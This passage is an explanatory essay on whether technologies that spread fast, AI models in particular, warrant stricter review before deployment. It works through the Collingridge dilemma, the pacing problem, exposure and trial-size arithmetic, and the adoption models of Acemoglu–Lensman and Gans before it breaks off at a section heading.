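# Should technologies that spread fast face stricter review before deployment?

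## What review before deployment is, and what fast spread means

Pre-deployment review means examining a technology, or the research behind it, before it is made available for ordinary use. Should a technology face more of it because it spreads fast and reaches many people, and does that justify stricter review of artificial intelligence (AI) than earlier technologies received? The question arises because practice differs so much between fields. A new medicine goes through years of trials before its maker may sell it, while a new AI model can go out to hundreds of millions of existing users on the day of its release. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT-5 for free to all users* (2025) reported that in August 2025 the American company OpenAI began offering its newest model to all users of its chatbot, ChatGPT, which nearly 700 million people used each week. By October 2026 OpenAI put the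 weekly figure above 1.2 billion, and according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*, people on the free plan were to get GPT-6 one day after paying customers.

Medicines do not spread especially fast, so something other than speed must explain most of the scrutiny they get. AI developers test their models before release, and OpenAI points readers to a "system card", a document on the model's safety, for GPT-6. The dispute is about how much testing there should be, who should do it and what should happen if the results are bad.

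### What a review can examine

Review sometimes applies to research, before there is a product. In the early 1970s, biologists paused experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, while experts assessed whether the modified organisms might multiply out of control. The only decision was whether the experiments should go ahead. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article on how societies manage technological hazards, counts this among the few cases in which scientists had to consider whether research itself might cause a catastrophe.

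More often a reviewer looks at the evidence about a product: what the tests measured, how well the testers ran them, and whether the results support the maker's claims. For AI models the usual tools are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and red teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave.

The decision to release is a separate matter, because the same evidence can support different decisions. A drug with severe side effects may be acceptable for treating a fatal cancer but not for treating headaches. Whoever decides has to consider who will get the product, what safeguards come with it and what people would use instead.

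People can easily ask for one of these reviews with arguments that support another. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, calls safety testing before deployment "necessary but not sufficient", partly because someone could steal or leak a dangerous model that its developer never meant to release. If that is right, it is a reason to review what laboratories build. It does little to show that review before deployment should be stricter, since a stolen model never goes through that review.

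### What "stricter" can mean

A regulator can make a review stricter by demanding more evidence, tolerating less risk, assigning a more independent reviewer, or giving the reviewer power to refuse approval. Any of these can change without the others.

A regulator that tolerates less risk needs more evidence. Suppose a regulator will accept a serious harm to at most 1 user in 1,000, and that harms strike users independently. If nobody is harmed in a trial of about 3,000 people, the regulator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit, because a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would fail to appear in such a trial only about 5% of the time (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). If the regulator lowers the limit to 1 in 10,000, the trial needs about 30,000 people.

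Wide reach seems to be a reason for the lower limit. On a service with 700 million users, a harm to 1 user in 10,000 affects 70,000 people. But the benefits also scale with the number of users, so a large total harm does not by itself show that the limit should move. That requires a further reason, such as that the harms together are worse than the sum of the individual harms, or that nobody could stop them in time.

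Whether a reviewer is independent is a separate question from whether it can block a release. A law can require a good deal of evidence and leave the maker to judge it, as the drafts of the European Union's AI Act did. *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Emborg, Verfassungsblog, 2023) reports that all three institutions' versions required providers of "high-risk" systems to set up risk management, meet data quality standards, and assess their own compliance before going to market. An outside body, by contrast, could test a model thoroughly but have no authority to stop its release. Medicines fall under approval regulation, in which the regulator specifies the experiments a maker must run and can refuse the government licence needed to sell the product.

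### What "fast" can mean

Speed of spread is the number of new users or uses a technology gains per unit of time. Reach is the number of people or organisations it affects at a given moment. Mains electricity has enormous reach but took decades to acquire it, while a hit mobile game may gain players quickly for a few weeks and then lose most of them.

How fast software spreads also depends on whether one counts users of the service or users of a particular model. In August 2026 OpenAI made a model called GPT-5.6 Luna the default for free users of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 1 billion people were using ChatGPT every week. Such an update may add no users to the service, but the model gains a huge number of users about as fast as the company chooses to switch it on. Measuring the growth of the service misses this. But if one counts the model's users instead,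 almost every update to a popular product spreads extraordinarily fast, including updates that change very little.

Fast spread is different from fast improvement, since a technology can improve quickly in the laboratory while hardly anyone uses it. Improvement matters to review mainly because test results for this year's model may not hold for the next one.

Some things, such as a cold virus, can also spread without further human choice, and people worried that recombinant DNA could do the same. The AI counterpart would be a model that copies itself onto new computers, and Centre for Future Generations mentions tests for self-replication by the research organisation METR. This matters because a company can end the spread of an ordinary product by no longer supplying it, but that would not stop something that multiplies on its own.

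Writers often mix these meanings. Emborg first claims that language models accelerate research, including research on AI, then notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while Facebook needed four and a half years. Both claims may be true, but they call for different remedies. A cap on new accounts would not affect how quickly laboratories build stronger models. An existing model could still gain users during a halt to training, such as the one that thousands of people called for in a March 2023 open letter.

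### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard account of why timing matters comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. To avoid a technology's harms, people have to know about them and be able to change the technology. Collingridge thought that these two conditions seldom hold together. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote from the book in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

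His example, which the philosopher Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, was the car. In 1908, engineers and governments could easily have altered how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today everyone can see the effects, but change is hard, partly because technologies come to depend on one another and changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political reason: by the time a technology's harms are clear, there are people and firms with an interest in keeping it as it is.

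Collingridge thought that attempts to predict the effects of a new technology were doomed, so he responded to the dilemma by advising people to make decisions that they could easily correct. In his definition, a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake imposes only small costs that they can remove quickly and at little expense. Genus and Stirling list some of his proposals for achieving this, among them keeping several technical options open and preferring systems of many small units to a few very large ones. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which applies the dilemma to AI, points out that Collingridge did not regard it as insurmountable. Many other people take the dilemma as an argument for early control. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological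 Determinism* (2018), a blog post critical of that conclusion, quotes the bioethicist Wendell Wallach, who preferred "upstream" management to rules that arrive once a technology is entrenched.

Croy pointed out that the advice to stay flexible gives little guidance in a particular case without some ability to predict. Keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could work out what monitoring it would cost or whether the expense would be worthwhile. But Croy added that such ignorance is seldom total. The electric car was a new technology in 1990, but people could forecast its effects far better than anyone could have forecast those of the 1908 car.

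This seems right, and the record of environmental regulation supports it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that societies have managed new technologies fairly well when the harm came about in a familiar way, such as through pollutants whose behaviour scientists already understood. The hard cases were those in which scientists did not yet know the mechanism of harm. In the 1970s, for example, chemists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons, industrial chemicals already in wide use, destroy the ozone layer. If early prediction were hopeless, testing before release would reveal little, but if prediction is a matter of degree, the value of a review depends on how much the available tests can predict about the technology under review.

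Fast spread may make the dilemma worse. Cars took decades to reshape cities, which left at least some time to notice their effects. A technology that millions of people depend on within months could become entrenched before anyone has learned much about it. This assumes that people learn about a technology at the same rate however fast it spreads, but wide use might also reveal harms sooner.

### The pacing problem

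Alongside Collingridge's difficulty, writers often mention the "pacing problem", which is that law changes more slowly than technology. Gary Marchant, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) that technologies were developing ever faster while legislatures, regulators and courts were, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some problems fall under outdated rules and others escape meaningful oversight. The volume that contains his chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), gives an example from American air-pollution law. Congress tied certain requirements to the ozone standard without allowing for changes in it, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically.

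A more recent case is the AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal covered systems designed for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT came out after the proposal, and Emborg recounts that negotiators were still arguing over how to treat general-purpose models in the last weeks of 2023.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats the pacing problem as compounding the Collingridge dilemma, which is fair as long as the two are kept distinct. A parliament that could legislate overnight in 1908 still would not have known what cars would do to the air, and even a society that foresaw such effects perfectly could take ten years to pass a law.

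Emborg names the two obvious responses, which are to speed up oversight or to slow down the development or deployment of the technology. Some writers reject the premise that law should keep pace with technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law-journal article, accepts that legislation may be unable to keep up and concludes that law "must not chase" technology. In *The Value of Waiting* (2025), Rinehart borrows from finance theory to argue that holding off on new rules has a value of its own, since a government that rewrites its rules for every innovation risks getting them wrong.

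Pre-deployment review changes who is harmed by slow institutions, without making the institutions faster. When a product needs a licence, a slow regulator keeps it from people who would have benefited from it, whereas a harmful product that needs no licence stays on the market, harming people, until the regulator acts.

### Lags and reversibility

Collingridge's definition of an easily corrected decision contains three quantities that one can, at least in principle, estimate for any technology.

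Detection lag is the time from the first harm to its recognition as an effect of the technology. It can last decades. Cars were on the road in 1908, but the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit did not trace Los Angeles smog to their exhaust until the 1950s.

Response lag is the time from recognising a harm to stopping or correcting it. For example, everyone on a street may know about a pothole for weeks before the council fills it.

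Reversibility is the degree to which people can undo a deployment and its effects. People can sometimes undo a deployment without undoing its effects. For example, a shop can take a faulty toaster off its shelves and refund the buyers, but this does not undo the damage from a kitchen fire the toaster has already caused.

The faster a technology spreads, the more people it can reach before a harm is noticed and stopped. Suppose a technology starts doing harm at launch, and people need six months to notice and another two to stop it. If it gains 1 million users a month, 8 million people will have adopted it by then, compared with 400 million if it gains 50 million a month. How worrying this is depends on how severe and reversible the harm is, and on whether people would notice it sooner with so many more users.

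### Four positions

Disagreements about fast-spreading technologies tend to be about these quantities and about what is lost while a product waits for release. Those who favour stricter review hold that a technology should meet a higher standard before release if it could reach millions of people before anyone notices a fault. Advocates of learning from use reply that ordinary use reveals much that no test can find, and that long reviews therefore delay both this knowledge and the technology's benefits. Others would set the standard by how severe the harm could be and how it would come about, regardless of how fast the technology spreads. Some would let a small group use the technology first and widen access only as evidence comes in.

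## The case for stricter review of technologies that spread faster

The argument for asking more of fast-spreading technologies begins with a multiplication. Suppose that a product harms some fraction of the people who use it, and that this goes on until somebody notices and puts a stop to it. Then:

people harmed before correction = harm rate × users reached during the detection and response lags

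Suppose a product harms 1 in 10,000 users at first use, and nobody stops the harm until a year after launch. It harms 10 people if it gains 100,000 users in that year, and 10,000 people if it gains 100 million. The risk to each user is the same in both cases, so a regulator who looked only at that risk would treat them alike.

Speed matters as well as eventual size. A product that picks up 100 million users evenly over 20 years has only 5 million after the first year. It harms 500 people before somebody fixes it, and the other 95 million users get the corrected version. The early customers in effect test the product for everybody else, but a product that reaches everyone in its first year has no such early customers.

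The length of the lag matters even more if harm builds up with use, as hearing loss from loud headphones does. Suppose that the product harms 1 user in 10,000 for each year of use and gains a steady 100 million users a year. After one year, the average user has had it for six months, and it has harmed about 5,000 people. Doubling the lag to two years quadruples the harm, to about 20,000 people, because there are twice as many users and they have had the product for twice as long on average.

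### How large a trial would have to be

Testers don't know the harm rate in advance, so they have to estimate it from a trial. If nobody in a trial of n people is harmed, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n (the "rule of three"). This is why the regulator in the earlier example needed 3,000 people to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000.

The true rate may be far below this upper bound. The bound also doesn't cover harms that the testers could not have seen. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to collecting evidence on side effects, advises readers of a trial that recorded no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and how long they followed the patients.

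Suppose a regulator wants fewer than H of N users to be harmed. The harm rate must then be below H/N. A trial of n people in which no one is harmed can show this only if 3/n is no larger than H/N, so n must be at least 3N/H.

If the regulator will accept 100 people harmed in the first year, the slow product, which reaches 100,000 people in that time, needs a trial of 3,000 people (3 × 100,000 / 100). The fast one, which reaches 100 million, needs a trial of 3 million. If the regulator approved the fast product after a trial of 3,000 in which nobody was harmed, the evidence would still be compatible with harm to as many as 100,000 people. If the true rate of harm is 1 in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that nobody in the smaller trial is harmed. The slow product would then harm about 10 people, well within the limit, while the fast one would harm about 10,000, or 100 times the limit.

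This problem is worse for small groups of users. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, points out that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as people of a certain age. If 1% of users have a condition that makes them vulnerable, a trial of 3,000 typical users contains about 30 of them. Even if none of the 30 is harmed, the rate of harm in that group could still be close to 10%. The slow product would have about 1,000 such users in its first year, but the fast one would have a million.

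This is probably the clearest argument for stricter review, but it also shows why such review may be impossible. Even vaccine trials, which are larger than most drug trials, usually recruit tens of thousands of people. A trial with 3 million participants is more or less a launch. If the product harmed 1 in 10,000 users, the trial would harm about 300 people, three times as many as the regulator was willing to accept after release. The testers could stop early, but then they would be doing what critics of long reviews recommend, which is to release the product and watch it closely.

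The required numbers are also somewhat too low, because the rule of three assumes that testers can tell when the product caused a harm, and often they cannot. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a 1,250-patient study of an inhaled painkiller. If none of the patients had developed liver trouble, the researchers could have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 liver events among such patients even without the drug, so they needed a comparison group of similar size, plus a further group of 10,000. Anxiety, poor exam results and lost jobs are all common without AI, so a trial testing whether an AI product caused them would have the same difficulty.

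### Large tests without users

AI developers can avoid part of the problem because they can test a model on a conversation without putting anyone at risk. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI, a larger sample than any drug company could test in a trial before launch. They removed identifying details from past conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and used automated graders to count the replies in which it misbehaved.

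But these models have an even larger reach. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of 1 million. A simulation of that size would miss it about 90% of the time, and by the rule of three, ruling out that rate would take about 30 million conversations without a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models handle billions of queries a day. At 1 billion a day, a failure that happens once in 10 million queries happens 100 times a day.

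Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tried to close this gap by extrapolation. They gave a model many variations of the same query and estimated each one's probability of producing a dangerous answer, even when none appeared. The highest of these probabilities rose in a regular way with the number of queries. In 86% of their tests on misuse, forecasts from 900 queries came within a factor of ten of the true risk among 90,000. This is encouraging, but going from a thousand queries to a billion is a much longer extrapolation.

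Another limit is that both methods measure what a model writes, whereas the exposure formula is about what happens to people afterwards. Using more conversations would not remove this limit.

### A small share of a very large number

At ChatGPT's scale, even a low rate can mean many people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of active users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With roughly 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

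The figure measures distress among users, not harm that ChatGPT caused. Many of these people would have been in the same state without it, and some may have found it helpful. To measure ChatGPT's effect, researchers would have to compare its users with similar non-users. OpenAI also warned that because such conversations are rare, small changes in method can change the estimate considerably.

Still, rare situations deserve attention in a product this large. If, hypothetically, the model responded well to 99% of these people, the remaining 1% would be about 12,000 people a week.

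OpenAI reported that a later update cut by an estimated 65% the replies that fell short of its standards in conversations about self-harm and suicide. If that is right, the earlier version, in use for several weeks, was giving nearly three times as many such replies. This fits the exposure argument quite well, since the fault reached a huge number of people before anybody corrected it.

Stricter review need not mean more subjects. The rule of three applies when testers sample ordinary use at random, but testers who already know what to look for can choose the hard cases. OpenAI tested two models on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Automated grading rated the new model as behaving as intended in 91% of cases and the earlier one in 77%, and a test of that size is enough to show such a difference. But this approach depends on somebody having thought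 of the problem beforehand.

### An economic model of waiting

In the arguments so far, the speed of spread is a given. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) instead asked how fast society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be dangerous.

In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one whose quality improves faster. The new technology may bring a "disaster", meaning it turns out to have many harmful uses. In their numerical example, people initially believe the chance of a disaster is 20%. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, so each year without one makes people more confident that it will never come. After about 16 years without a disaster, they believe the chance is 10%.

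Acemoglu and Lensman model learning by waiting, in which people learn about the technology's possible misuses at the same rate whether one sector uses it or all of them do. They chose this assumption partly for simplicity, but also consider it reasonable because people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

If the disaster happens, every sector suffers damage for as long as it uses the new technology. The damage is proportional to the technology's quality, on the grounds that more capable systems do more harm when people misuse them. Most sectors would then like to return to the old technology, but each has a 50% chance of being stuck with the new one. The article's example is chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

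For each sector, then, a planner who cares about the whole economy compares the extra output now with the risk of getting stuck later. The result is a damage threshold, L. The planner adopts the new technology in every sector where a disaster would do less damage than L, measured as a multiple of the sector's output with that technology. If the technology suits all sectors equally well, as in the numerical example, the threshold is:

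L = 1 + (ρ − g_N) × [(1 − 1/r) / (μλη) − (1/r) / (ρ − g_O)]

Here r is the quality of the new technology relative to the old one, and g_N and g_O are their respective growth rates. In the article, g_O is 2% and ρ, the rate at which people discount the future, is 4%. The product μλη is the risk per year that a disaster arrives and the sector cannot switch back. Its factors are the current belief that there will be a disaster (μ), the rate at which a disaster arrives if there is one (λ, 5% a year) and the chance that the sector cannot switch back (η, 50%).

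Suppose people now put the chance of a disaster at 10% and the new technology is 20% better than the old one. The yearly risk is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0025. The first term in the square brackets is 66.7 and the second is 41.7, so the difference is 25. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, L is 1 + 0.014 × 25 = 1.35. If it improves by 3.8% a year, L is 1 + 0.002 × 25 = 1.05. If damages are spread evenly between one and five times a sector's output, as the article assumes, the planner should adopt the technology in 8.75% of sectors in the slower case (0.35/4) but in only 1.25% in the faster one (0.05/4).

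Faster improvement therefore calls for slower adoption, because a sector stuck with a harmful technology loses more every year as improvements make the technology more harmful. If the loss grows by 2.6% a year and people discount the future at 4%, the stream of losses is worth about 71 times the first year's loss. If the loss grows by 3.8% a year, the stream is worth 500 times the first year's loss. This sevenfold difference accounts for the entire gap between 8.75% and 1.25%.

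The calculation holds the belief and the quality gap fixed, although both change over time. When Acemoglu and Lensman let them change, the best path to full adoption takes about 40 years at 2.6% growth and almost 60 years at 3.8%. These numbers should not be taken too seriously, because the 20% starting belief is simply twice the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, and the 3.8% case is extreme, with a growth rate very close to the discount rate.

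The direction of the result depends especially on two assumptions. In an appendix to their working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) showed that if the damage from a disaster stays the same however capable the technology becomes, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner. The same holds in the 2024 article for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. Better AI would quite plausibly do more damage in a cyberattack, but it is much less obvious that it would make users more bored with their jobs.

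### What the model says about firms and about review

Unregulated firms in the model adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by setting the damage to the firm at the square root of the damage to society, so when society loses four times a sector's output, the firm loses only twice that output. With the threshold at 1.35, firms would adopt the technology in about 21% of sectors instead of 8.75%.

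Firms may also adopt a new technology for harmful uses before safer ones. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, in which case it would arrive early. A tax at the same rate in every sector would delay adoption but could not change the order. Taxes tailored to each sector could change it, but the government would need to know a great deal about the damage each use would cause.

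Acemoglu and Lensman propose a simpler alternative, which they call a regulatory sandbox. Sectors with low potential damage may use the technology freely, while the government bans it from the more dangerous ones until a set date. They prove that, if firms in every sector bear less than the full damage, some policy of this kind is better than no regulation.

This work is easy to overinterpret because "faster" in its model means faster improvement, not faster spread. The planner chooses the speed of spread, and the advice is to slow it down. The model includes no tests, so it can't be used to judge whether a harder test would be worthwhile. It leads naturally to proposals to cap the pace of rollout, the subject of *Technology Speed Limits* (2026).

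The model's best support for holding fast-spreading technologies to a higher standard before release seems to be a result in the working paper. If the government can only set a uniform tax, and the uses most harmful to society are the ones that cost firms least, the best policy keeps every sector on the old technology until a certain date, when all of them switch at once. The simultaneous switch is a little like releasing a product to everybody on the same day. With the parameters above and growth of 2.6%, the article's formulas put that date at about 35 years, while a planner who could go sector by sector would start after about 18 years. The dates differ because gradual adoption can begin with the safest uses, but a technology that arrives everywhere at once has to be safe enough for the average use.

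### Harms that nobody pays for

Acemoglu and Lensman simply assume that firms bear only part of the damage. This might be true of AI for at least two reasons.

Some of the harm falls on people who are not customers. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, writing in the Washington University Law Review, argues that AI developers do not bear harms that are spread thinly over society, and that competition pushes them to release more capable systems anyway. He describes how Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned answers written with ChatGPT because they looked reliable but were often wrong, and the site could not check them all. People could produce these answers quickly and for free, but the site and its readers had to find the mistakes.

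Stack Overflow could see what was happening and defend itself. But if a technology makes public debate slightly worse for everyone, no single person loses enough to sue, and it would be hard to prove who was responsible. Users also cannot consent to such harms on behalf of others. This weakens the common objection to demands for testing that adults should be free to try risky products.

The other reason is that a company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose a firm has $1 billion in assets and its product has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the firm can lose no more than its assets, so its expected loss is $10 million. A $50 million safeguard that removed the risk would cost the firm more than it saved, even though it would prevent $1 billion of expected damage. The threat of lawsuits would not make the safeguard worth buying for the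 firm, even if the courts worked perfectly.

Fast spread could make a company less able to pay for the harm it causes, because it may gain users far more quickly than assets. The largest AI developers can afford to pay for most ordinary harms, so for them this argument applies mainly to catastrophes. Governments could also require insurance, which would leave insurers to judge safety.

But neither reason depends on speed. A factory that slowly poisons a river also harms people who never bought its products, and may go bankrupt before compensating them. Uncompensated harm is a reason not to leave the decision to the maker. Speed strengthens that reason only because more damage occurs before taxes, lawsuits or new laws can limit it.

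### Which premises the argument needs

The most doubtful step in the argument for huge trials is the fixed limit of 100 people harmed, because a product's benefits also grow with its number of users. A regulator who instead accepted a fixed rate of harm would ask for trials of the same size from both products.

A better argument does not need the fixed limit. Finding a fault before release protects every later user, but the cost of looking for it may be the same however many users there are. Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 1% chance of revealing a fault that would harm 1 user in 10,000, at a cost of $100,000 per person harmed. The test is then worth 10 cents per user. It is not worth running for a product that would reach 100,000 people before anybody corrected the fault, where the benefit is $10,000, but it is for one that would reach 100 million, where the benefit is $10 million.

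But testing can delay a launch, and the cost of delay also grows with the number of users. If the same test held up the launch for a month, and a month's use was worth 50 cents to each user, the delay would cost $50 million for the fast product, five times what the test is worth. So fast spread is a good reason to demand tests that cost money but take little time, such as larger simulations or more outside experts working in parallel. It is a much weaker reason to demand tests that take months, unless the harm is very severe or falls on people who do not share in the benefits.

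The argument also depends on the detection lag staying roughly the same when a product spreads faster, which may not happen. If doctors recognise a side effect once they have seen ten cases, they will recognise it much sooner in a product with more users. The economist Joshua Gans made a similar argument in a 2025 reply to Acemoglu and Lensman, using a model in which people learn about harms through use.

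Having more users does little to reveal a harm that takes a long time to appear. If a product caused an illness ten years after first use, nobody would see a case before the tenth year, whether the product had a thousand users or a billion. Rapid spread would be most dangerous in such cases, but testing before release would also help least, because a six-month trial of 3 million people would find no cases either. Testers might notice early warning signs if they understood how the harm came about. Otherwise, the remedy would have to be slower adoption, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, and merely requiring a larger trial would give a regulator a false sense of security.

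Finally, a long lag does little damage if people can easily undo what happened in the meantime. If a chatbot gives a billion people bad film recommendations for a year, the harm is not serious. The case for stricter review is much stronger for harms such as deaths or irreversible changes to schools and workplaces, and strongest where a test of reasonable length could have revealed the problem in time.

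## The case for early release and learning from use

Supporters of early release think people mostly discover a technology's problems by using it, so a long wait before release delays the benefits without teaching anyone much. The model by Acemoglu and Lensman instead assumes that people learn about a technology's dangers as time passes, however many people use it. Supporters of early release think this assumption is usually wrong.

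### What its supporters say

OpenAI calls its version of this view "iterative deployment". The company releases a series of gradually more capable systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. The basic reason, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), is that even careful testing cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model. For example, two years after opening its language model GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

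OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives a fuller version of the argument. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, people could learn little about the dangerous system from existing ones, and could at best practise by treating those with exaggerated caution. OpenAI now gives this as its reason for initially withholding GPT-2, an early language model. It has since come to expect gradual progress, in which experience with one system helps make the next one safe, and it concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It adds that early release gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit sooner.

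The case for early release does not require a company to release a model to everyone at once. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy lead who worked on the GPT-2 release, objected to the company's account of it. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one, so the release was already iterative deployment. OpenAI's 2023 statement also describes releasing systems "to a steadily broadening group of people", which is hard to reconcile with offering a new model to nearly 700 million weekly users from its first day.

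Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, makes a broader case for all technologies. He argues for "permissionless innovation", which lets people try new technologies and business models by default, without asking for approval. His draft chapter *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022) contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which an innovation is "guilty until proven innocent".

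Thierer mainly objects that precaution stops people from learning by trial and error. He adds that it can also fail to protect people, because rules written in advance miss harms that nobody anticipated. Such rules also tend to stay in force for a long time. He cites a 2017 Deloitte survey that found American agencies had never updated 68% of federal regulations. He would instead deal with harms after they occur, through lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025), he argued to Congress for a "learning period" moratorium on AI regulation.

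In Pethokoukis and Howell (2024), *Regulating AI*, an interview, the regulation scholar Bronwyn Howell gives a good example of a rule that came too early, which required a man with a flag to walk in front of every car. Lawmakers were thinking of runaway horses, but a car was easier to control than a horse. Pedestrians also learned to watch for the man instead of the car, so they were unprepared when he went away.

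Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, makes a related argument from history. He points out that regulators waited until particular uses of steam and electricity proved dangerous, then regulated those uses. Rules on rail safety, for example, remained relevant when railways moved from steam to diesel and electric power. He would treat AI the same way. If it makes mass surveillance cheap, he suggests, the remedy may be a law that covers surveillance with or without AI.

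But steam and electricity spread slowly enough that regulators could wait for the first accidents and still act before most people had adopted either technology. By the time a new chatbot causes its first accidents, a billion people may already use it. The historical record therefore does not show whether waiting is wise for a technology that spreads fast.

### Gans's model

Gans (2025) built a small model of learning from use in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*. The details here follow the 2024 draft.

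The model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses the share x of the economy that adopts AI. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period, and partial adoption brings a proportionate share of it. With probability μ the technology is harmful, in which case full adoption also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner doesn't know in advance whether the technology is harmful, but if it is, the planner finds out by the end of the first period with probability x. Adoption in half of the economy therefore gives an even chance of discovering the harm, and full adoption makes discovery certain. The planner then chooses again for the second period, whose payoff is discounted slightly by a factor δ.

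Suppose that b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9. If the planner could learn nothing, adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm, μ, were below b/d = 0.25.

Now suppose that the planner can learn from use, and can drop the technology if it turns out to be harmful. Full adoption yields b − μd on average in the first period. By the second period the planner knows the truth. With probability 1 − μ the technology is harmless and the planner keeps it, and otherwise the planner drops it and gets nothing. The total is:

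b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b = 1 − 4μ + 0.9(1 − μ) = 1.9 − 4.9μ

This is positive if μ is below 1.9/4.9, or about 0.39. At μ = 0.35, for example, the planner expects to lose 0.4 in the first period. But there is a 65% chance that the technology will prove harmless, and this makes the second period worth 0.585, so trying it is worthwhile overall. In general, the threshold is (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). (The draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would give 0.61, but the algebra gives a plus.)

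The result changes if adoption is irreversible, so that whatever share of the economy adopts AI in the first period must keep it in the second. Full adoption still reveals the truth, but by then the planner can't do anything with it. It can therefore be better to leave part of the economy out, because that part can stay out if the news is bad. If the planner intends to expand to full adoption unless harm appears, the expected payoff is:

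x(b − μd) + δ[(b − μd) + μ(d − b)x(1 − x)]

The last term is the value of learning, which depends on the chance of discovering a harm, x, times the share of the economy that the discovery can still protect, 1 − x. At μ = 0.2, the payoff is highest when about 69% of the economy adopts. (The draft's formula for this share gives 94%, which does not follow from its payoff function.) Full adoption is best only when μ is at most about 0.15.

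| Chance that AI is harmful (μ) | Best first-period adoption without learning | With learning, reversible | With learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | full | full | full |
| 0.20 | full | full | 69% |
| 0.27 | none | full | 45% |
| 0.35 | none | full | none |
| 0.45 | none | none | none |

The row for 0.27 is perhaps the most surprising, because the planner expects the technology to do more harm than good and cannot undo its adoption, yet still does best by trying it in almost half of the economy. This holds only for a narrow range of beliefs, which ends at about 0.29.

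*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, says that learning from use turns the precautionary argument "on its head". That is fair for the reversible case but too strong as a general claim. In the irreversible case, at μ = 0.2, the possibility of learning makes the planner more cautious, because a planner who could not learn would adopt AI everywhere.

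### Releasing now or testing first

Gans also considers what he calls "lab learning", in which testers may discover a harm without anybody adopting the technology. He does not try to say in his draft which kind of learning is better, but we can make a rough comparison with the same numbers. Suppose a regulator holds the technology back for the whole first period while testers run a perfect test. The planner then gets nothing in the first period and adopts the technology in the second only if it is harmless, for an expected payoff of 0.9(1 − μ).

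At μ = 0.2, a perfect test is worth 0.72. If adoption is reversible, immediate release is better, at 0.92. If adoption is irreversible, the test is much better, because the best partial release is worth only 0.43. At μ = 0.35, the test is better in both cases. Even a test with a 60% chance of revealing the harm would be slightly better than immediate release of a reversible technology.

So the model gives no general reason to prefer release to review. Release is better in the model if the technology is probably worth having and people can easily abandon it, while review is better if either condition fails and the tests are reasonably good. These numbers also depend on the two periods counting about equally. If harms surfaced within months and a safe product stayed useful for many years, the second period would matter far more. If it counted ten times as much as the first, the planner in the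 reversible case would accept a chance of harm of up to 0.79 to find out whether the technology was safe.

### When recognition depends on the number of cases

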